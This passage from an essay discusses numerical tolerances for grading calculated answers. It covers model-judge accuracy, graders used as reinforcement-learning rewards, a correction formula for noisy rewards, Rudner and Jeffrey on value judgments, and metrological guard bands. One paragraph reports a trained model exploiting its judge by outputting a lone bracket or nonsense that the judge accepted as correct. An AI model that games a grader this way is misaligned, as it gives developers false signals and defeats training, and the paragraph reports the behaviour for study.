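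Huang and colleagues then gave model judges the answers that a rule-based grader had not accepted. The 3-billion-parameter version of xVerify accepted 78% of the correct answers among them, and 90% of the answers it accepted were correct. A general-purpose model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, accepted 59% of the correct answers, and 79% of the answers it accepted were correct. The model judges therefore removed many false rejections but added some false acceptances.

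xVerify did less well on scientific answers in the test by Zheng and colleagues. The table shows how often four judges agreed with the human experts.

| Judge | Physics | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|
| SCI-Verifier-8B | 79.6% | 80.6% |
| GPT-5 | 74.6% | 88.0% |
| xVerify-8B | 55.6% | 80.8% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 54.2% | 80.4% |

About half the answers in the whole test are correct, so a judge that guessed would score about 50%. xVerify-8B did only slightly better than that in physics. However, Zheng and colleagues chose answers on which five language models had disagreed, so all these judges would probably make fewer mistakes on ordinary answers. SCI-Verifier-8B had an advantage because its training data came from the same process as the test.

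Zheng and colleagues attribute the low physics scores mainly to complicated algebra, such as factorising an expression or approximating it by a series. A judge that struggles to recognise equivalent formulas may or may not be good at comparing numbers such as 294 and 294.3.

None of these studies tests a model judge by changing only the distance between the answer and the reference. A researcher could easily do this by keeping the question, unit and wording the same, submitting answers from 0.1% to 10% away from 294.3 J, and having the judge grade each one many times. The acceptance rate at each distance would show the judge's effective tolerance and how consistently the judge applies it.

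The same test could also show whether the judge favours round numbers. Answers of 300 J and 288.6 J are both 1.9% from the reference, so a percentage tolerance accepts or rejects both. A model judge might accept 300 J more often because it looks like a rounded answer.

### When grades become training rewards

Developers also use graders to train language models. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems and receives a reward of 1 for each answer the grader accepts and 0 for each it rejects. Training then makes the model more likely to repeat the responses that were rewarded. A grading error during training can therefore change what the model learns as well as its score.

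Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with several graders. Before this training, the model averaged 41.0% on six mathematics benchmarks. Training with a rule-based grader raised the average to 55.0%. Having a general-purpose model judge recheck the answers that the rule-based grader rejected raised it to 57.3%.

A judge that does better on a fixed test can still do worse when it grades a model during training. Huang and colleagues trained a judge to recognise more correct answers, and it beat the general-purpose model it was based on. But after about 450 rounds of training, the model it was grading began to output a single opening bracket or long strings of nonsense, which the judge marked correct, and performance collapsed. A rule-based tolerance would reject these answers because there is no number to compare.

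xVerify was more robust. It gives a verdict without first writing out any reasoning, and it accepted meaningless symbols 0.2% of the time, compared with 29.5% for the judge that Huang and colleagues had trained. It also remained reliable throughout a training run.

Cai and colleagues obtained less encouraging results with model judges. They trained four models and averaged their scores over six mathematics benchmarks:

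| Model | Before training | Rule-based grader | Model judge | Rule-based grader, with a model judge rechecking rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3 | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2 | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6 | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2 | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 |

The rule-based grader outperformed the model judge for all four models, and rechecking the rule-based grader's rejections helped only one model. Huang and colleagues, however, found a clear benefit from rechecking, so its effect may depend on the judge and the model being trained. Neither study tested different numerical tolerances.

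Cai and colleagues also worked out how random grading errors affect the reward. Let a be the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the grader accepts, and b the false rejection rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. The average rewards are

correct answer: 1 − b
wrong answer: a

The difference is 1 − a − b. If a is 10% and b is 20%, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the difference falls from 1 to 0.7. The model still learns in the right direction, but the signal is weaker. If developers know both rates, they can correct each reward R with the formula

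(R − a)/(1 − a − b)

This turns a reward of 1 into 1.29 and a reward of 0 into −0.14. Correct answers then receive an average reward of 1 and wrong answers an average of 0, as they would with a perfect grader.

The formula assumes that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass and every correct answer equally likely to fail, but under a tolerance, whether a wrong answer passes depends on how close it is to the correct one. An off-by-one answer of 10,001 always passes under a 0.01% tolerance, so its average reward is 1, the same as for the correct answer. In the medical-physics problems, leaving out either of two small correction factors never led to a rejection, so training on those grades wouldn't discourage the omission. Correcting for the average error rate wouldn't help, because the right and wrong methods would still earn the same reward.

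In one experiment, Cai and colleagues simulated a grader whose errors depended on how the answer was written. It accepted 20% of wrong answers. It rejected 5% of correct answers in a standard format, but 45% of those in riskier formats, such as decimals. Training with this grader lowered Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's average score from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the correction formula, the model reached 31.2%.

The correction helped even though the errors violated its assumption, perhaps because the grader still rewarded correct answers more often than wrong ones in every format. The experiment doesn't show that the pattern of errors caused the harm, because the false acceptance rate was also 20%, twice the rate in Cai and colleagues' main simulations.

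## Arguments over whether the task fixes its own tolerance

A grader defending a tolerance may say that the task requires it. The strong version of this claim is that the task determines a single tolerance, so for the lifted-mass problem 1% might be right and both 0.5% and 2% wrong. A weaker version is that the task only sets limits, so 0.01% is too strict and 20% too loose, but the grader has to choose among the values in between. It's also possible that the task doesn't constrain the tolerance at all and the choice is entirely the grader's.

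The four main arguments for the strong claim are based on the question's rounding instruction, the precision of the data, the purpose of the result and the smallest mistake worth catching.

### The rounding instruction

If a question asks for the energy to three significant figures and the correct answer is 294 J, it seems that only 294 J should pass.

A question can fix its own tolerance if it specifies everything that affects the final digits. Suppose the lifted-mass problem gives g as 9.81 m/s² and the instructions are to round only at the end. Every student who follows them correctly gets 294 J, so an answer of 293 J or 295 J contains a mistake, and the grader needs no further tolerance.

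The argument fails when the instruction covers only the final answer. Suppose the load falls back down the same 12.0 m, and the question asks for its kinetic energy on landing, to three figures. One student multiplies the mass, g and the height, and gets 294 J. Another works out the speed first (15.34 m/s), rounds it to 15.3 m/s and calculates

½ × 2.50 × 15.3² = 292.6 J

which is 293 J to three figures. Both students wrote three figures, as the question required, but the instruction doesn't settle whether a difference of one in the last digit passes. A grader who allows one unit in the last digit would accept 293 J, and so would one who allows 2%. A grader who requires an exact match would reject it. Some instructions even permit two answers, as JEE Advanced does by letting candidates either truncate or round.

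Benchmark designers may also ask for more digits than they check. Nusrat asks for four significant figures in the beam-calibration problems. Rounding to four figures changes an answer by at most 0.05%, but the tolerance for these problems is 0.5%. An instruction about digits therefore sets only a minimum for the tolerance. A grader who asks for three figures can't fairly reject 294 J when the reference is 294.3 J.

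### The precision of the data

A result can't be more reliable than the data behind it, so error propagation might seem to supply the tolerance.

For real measurements, this is often a good argument. Suppose several students measure the density of the same metal block. Each finds a mass of about 50.0 g, with a possible error of 0.1 g (0.2%), and a volume of about 20.0 mL, with a possible error of 0.5 mL (2.5%). The worst-case error in the density is 2.7%, so a 1% tolerance would fail some careful students because the measuring cylinder is imprecise.

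Even here, the grader must decide how many careful students it is acceptable to fail, because error propagation gives only the size of the uncertainty. If 0.2% and 2.5% are standard uncertainties and the errors follow a normal distribution, a tolerance of one combined standard uncertainty (2.5%) accepts about 68% of careful students, and a tolerance of two (5.0%) accepts about 95%.

The argument fails for most textbook problems, because their authors intend the data as exact. The solver and the author both use 2.50 kg for the load on the hoist, so the precision of that number can't make their answers differ.

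Treating textbook data as measurements can also give absurd tolerances. If 2.50 kg, 9.81 m/s² and 12.0 m are each uncertain by half a unit in the last digit, the worst-case error in the energy is 0.7%. If the author had written 2.5 kg, 9.8 m/s² and 12 m, the worst-case error would be 6.7%. The energy would be almost the same, but the student who miscopied the mass and got 306 J would pass because the author left out a few digits.

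Physics LE's *Instructor Guide* describes problems with randomly generated values, usually in about 100 versions. Their printed digits do not indicate any instrument's precision. One student may have to subtract 9.7 from 10.2 and another 2.7 from 14.2. If each number is uncertain by 0.05, the first difference is uncertain by 20% and the second by 0.9%, so a tolerance based on error propagation would be over 20 times looser for the first student. Physics LE avoids a similar inequality in its significant-figure rules. It applies only the multiplication rule when a solution mixes addition or subtraction with multiplication or division, because the addition rule could require different numbers of significant figures in different versions.

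A defender of the argument could propagate the solver's rounding errors instead of measurement errors. Nusrat did something close to this by changing the inputs slightly and measuring how far the result moved. But Nusrat still had to choose how much to change each input (up to 0.05%) and what share of the problems to cover (99%).

### The purpose of the result

Engineers usually calculate a number to use it, and the use can determine how accurate the number must be. Suppose an engineer needs a spring that can store the energy of the lifted load, and the supplier sells springs rated at 250, 300 and 350 J. Any answer above 250 J and up to 300 J leads the engineer to buy the right spring. This range accepts 290, 294 and 300 J and rejects 306 J.

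That tolerance also accepts 260 J, which is 12% too low and almost certainly comes from a mistake. The engineer would still choose the right spring with that answer, but a teacher wants to know whether the student can do the calculation. The purpose of the result and the purpose of the test can therefore call for different tolerances.

Most textbook problems don't state how the answer will be used. The original lifted-mass problem doesn't mention a spring, and a grader who invents one could just as easily invent another with different ratings.

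Knowing how an answer will be used doesn't always tell us what tolerance to use. The calculations in Nusrat's benchmark help determine how much radiation a patient receives. The professional report TG-114 sets action levels, which are differences large enough to need attention, but only for comparing two independent calculations. Nusrat found no official tolerance for comparing one answer with an exact reference.

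The two comparisons need different limits. Independent calculations use different algorithms and data, so they can disagree even when both are sound. In the benchmark, the solver and the reference program start from the same printed numbers, so there are fewer legitimate reasons for their answers to differ. In one type of problem, the solver has to correct for the distance from the radiation source, and leaving out the correction makes the machine setting 3.0 to 6.5% too high. If a grader used a limit of, say, 5% from a comparison between two algorithms, some of these wrong settings would pass.

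### The smallest mistake worth catching

A grader could instead set the tolerance just below the smallest error caused by a mistake that matters. For example, leaving out the distance correction changes the answer by at least 3.0%, so Nusrat's 1% tolerance for these problems catches it. The answers of one model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, matched this mistake in 19 of 20 problems. But a 2% tolerance would also have caught it, so the mistake sets only an upper limit on the tolerance.

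Let d be the largest relative difference from the reference among the answers a grader wants to accept, and e the smallest among those the grader wants to reject. A tolerance τ separates the two groups only if

d ≤ τ < e

The table applies this to the lifted-mass problem, with a reference of 294.3 J and tolerances in steps of 0.1%.

| Answers to accept | Answer to reject | Tolerances that work |
|---|---|---|
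| 294 J (three figures) | 306 J (mass miscopied) | 0.2% to 3.9% |
| 294 J and 290 J (two figures) | 306 J | 1.5% to 3.9% |
| 294 J, 290 J and 300 J (g taken as 10 m/s²) | 306 J | 2.0% to 3.9% |
| 294 J | 296.8 J (height misread) | 0.2% to 0.8% |
| 294 J and 290 J | 296.8 J | none |

The argument fails for the case in the last row. Misreading the height changes the answer by 0.8%, while correctly rounding the answer to two figures changes it by 1.5%, so any tolerance tight enough to reject the misreading also rejects the correct rounding. The grader could solve this by requiring three figures, but that would change the question.

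Even when some tolerance works, the grader has to decide which answers belong in the first two columns, because the physics doesn't determine whether a student who rounds to two figures deserves the mark.

### Weighing the two kinds of error

The opposing view is that every tolerance weighs false rejection against false acceptance, and so reflects how much the grader cares about each.

Suppose 100 answers are between 1% and 2% away from the reference, and an expert who reads the working finds 70 of them correct. Widening the tolerance from 1% to 2% prevents 70 false rejections and adds 30 false acceptances. If the two errors are equally bad, the grader should widen the tolerance. In a licensing exam, a false acceptance might be three times as bad as a false rejection. The 30 false acceptances would then do as much harm as 90 false rejections, so the grader should keep the tolerance at 1%.

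In general, if a false acceptance is k times as bad as a false rejection, widening is worthwhile when

(correct answers newly accepted) > k × (wrong answers newly accepted)

An expert can count the answers, but someone has to choose k.

Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, made a similar argument about science. Scientists accept or reject hypotheses that the evidence never completely verifies, so they have to decide when it is strong enough. Rudner argued that how strong it must be depends on how serious a mistake would be, ethically. We would want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but could accept less certainty that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

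Rudner also applied the argument to statistical tests. Researchers often use a significance level of 5% or 1%, which sets the risk of a mistaken conclusion they will accept. He quoted a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the usual levels.

Rudner wasn't writing about grading, so applying his argument to tolerances is an inference. The hypothesis would be that the student solved the problem correctly, and the evidence would be the submitted number. But Rudner asks how probable a hypothesis must be before a scientist accepts it, while a tolerance is a distance from the reference. To connect the two, the grader has to know how likely an answer at a given distance is to come from a correct solution. In the example above, the expert's count of 70 in 100 gives that probability.

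Opponents are probably right that every tolerance involves such judgments, but the judgments often make no difference. Widening the tolerance is worthwhile for any k if all the newly accepted answers are correct, and for no k if they are all wrong. The choice of k affects the result only when correct and incorrect answers are mixed near the limit.

### Jeffrey's reply to Rudner

One objection to Rudner is that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave others to decide whether to accept or reject it. Rudner answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 90% has still accepted a hypothesis, namely that the probability is 90%.

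Jeffrey (1956) defended the objection in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*. One of his examples is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The hypothesis doesn't specify whether a doctor will give the vaccine to children or a vet will give it to pet monkeys. The evidence might be good enough for the monkeys but not for the children, so a single decision to accept or reject the hypothesis couldn't suit both. Applying the strictest standard to every use would be wrong for all the less demanding ones.

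Jeffrey therefore suggested that the scientist give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each of them decide. He replied to Rudner that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses about probabilities than accepting any others. But he admitted that his view faced great difficulties. It required a satisfactory theory of probability, and it didn't resemble ordinary science, in which textbooks list the laws of electromagnetism without giving their probabilities.

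In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele agrees with critics that Rudner's argument is flawed but defends a version of his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers.

Under Jeffrey's proposal, a grader would report the size of the error instead of a pass or fail, though applying the proposal to grading is again an inference. Benchmark designers could easily publish that an answer was 1.9% high, for example, and let readers apply their own tolerances. The vaccine example also counts against the argument from purpose, because a problem's purpose can't set the tolerance if the problem states no use, just as the standard for a vaccine can't be set without knowing the patient.

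An examiner who has to award or withhold a mark can't leave the decision to someone else. Jeffrey doesn't deny that such decisions depend on what is at stake, but he argues that the doctor and the vet should make them instead of the scientist. An examiner is in the doctor's position, so Rudner's point applies to pass-or-fail grading even if Jeffrey is right about science.

### Guard bands and decision rules

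Metrologists, who study measurement, face a similar problem when they check whether a product meets a specification. They separate the specification limit, which defines the acceptable true values, from the decision rule, which determines how to judge whether an item meets that limit when the measurement is uncertain.

The decision rule may use a stricter limit for the measured value than for the true value. The gap between the two limits is called a guard band. In OIML's guide, consumer's risk is the probability that an inspector accepts an item that doesn't meet the specification (false acceptance), and producer's risk is the probability that the inspector rejects one that does (false rejection).

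One of the guide's examples is a Zener diode, an electronic component that must break down, or begin to conduct in reverse, at −5.40 V or lower. An inspector measures −5.47 V, with a standard uncertainty of 0.05 V. The measurement is on the right side of the limit by

(5.47 − 5.40) / 0.05 = 1.4 standard uncertainties

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the diode has a 92% probability of meeting the specification. The guide's table of probabilities gives the guard band for any required level of confidence. For 95%, it is 1.64 standard uncertainties, or 0.082 V.

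| Decision rule | Guard band | Highest reading accepted | Result for −5.47 V |
|---|---|---|---|
| no guard band | 0 V | −5.400 V | accept |
| at least 90% confidence | 0.064 V | −5.464 V | accept |
| at least 95% confidence | 0.082 V | −5.482 V | reject |
| at least 99% confidence | 0.117 V | −5.517 V | reject |

An inspector who accepts this diode takes an 8% risk that it is faulty, but rejecting it probably means discarding a good one. The inspector can't tell from the specification which is better, because it doesn't include the cost of either mistake. OIML notes that if the goal is to minimise cost and there is a suitable economic model, the problem becomes a direct calculation. In grading, that would mean the best tolerance could be calculated once someone had chosen k and counted the correct and incorrect answers.

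ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from the global association for laboratory accreditation, makes the same separation. Without a guard band, an item measured exactly at the limit has a 50% chance of being outside it, if errors in both directions are equally likely. An item can also pass with one guard band and fail with a larger one. ILAC therefore expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the rule before measuring. The customer specifies the rule and bears the risk. People should also choose between ASTM's absolute and rounding methods in advance.

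A guard band can protect either party. For the diode it makes acceptance harder, which protects the buyer. Police need to be confident that a driver exceeded the limit before issuing a speeding ticket, so their guard band goes above the limit and protects the driver. Anti-doping laboratories similarly add 1.645 times the largest acceptable standard uncertainty to the permitted level of a substance. If the permitted level were 100 units and that uncertainty were 10, an athlete would fail only above about 116 units.

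ILAC also describes rules with four outcomes, where results close to the limit get a "conditional pass" or "conditional fail". Graders could adapt this by having a person read the working when an answer is close to the limit.

Graders usually publish only one number, such as 2%, which mixes the two questions together. They could instead state which solutions count as correct, such as any sound method that uses g between 9.8 and 10 m/s² and rounds the result to at least two figures, and then state the rule for judging the final number. With a 2% rule, the student who misread the height would still pass, but it would be clear that the grader had decided to tolerate this false acceptance.

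The comparison with metrology is limited because most graders can't yet calculate the risks of a tolerance. An inspector can calculate the equivalent risks for a meter by calibrating it to estimate its uncertainty, but most graders don't know how often students make mistakes of each size.

### When the task determines, bounds or leaves open the tolerance

Some tasks determine their own tolerance. A neutral carbon atom has six electrons, so a grader who asks for the number should accept only 6. A calculation also has only one acceptable answer if the question completely specifies the data, the method and the rounding.

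For most calculated quantities, the task limits the tolerance to a range rather than fixing it. The tolerance must be wide enough to allow for differences between sound solutions, but narrow enough to exclude the mistakes the grader wants to catch. The grader helps set both limits by deciding which solutions are sound enough and which mistakes matter.

Designers can make choosing a tolerance easier by writing questions on which sound methods agree. The answers in *SpatialBench* are generally meant to stay the same under any reasonable algorithm and settings. For example, its designers suggest asking which of two cell populations an analysis separates more strongly. The answer is the name of a population, so the grader doesn't need a numerical tolerance.

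Tasks that give no indication of their tolerance are harder to find. An open estimate comes close, such as "Roughly how much energy does it take to lift a car onto a truck?" Students have to choose the car's mass and the height. A mass of 1,000 kg and a height of 1.0 m give about 10 kJ, while 2,500 kg and 1.5 m give about 37 kJ. The question doesn't specify how much variation to allow, but an answer of 1 J is still wrong.

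Nusrat's finding about the medical documents shows only that their writers didn't set a tolerance for grading. The tasks may still limit which tolerances are suitable. In the problems that need the distance correction, the tolerance has to be wide enough to allow for rounding and below 3.0% to catch every answer that omits the correction. A tolerance of 1.5% would have met both conditions as well as 1% did, but it wasn't on the fixed list Nusrat chose from (0.2, 0.5, 1, 2 and 5%).
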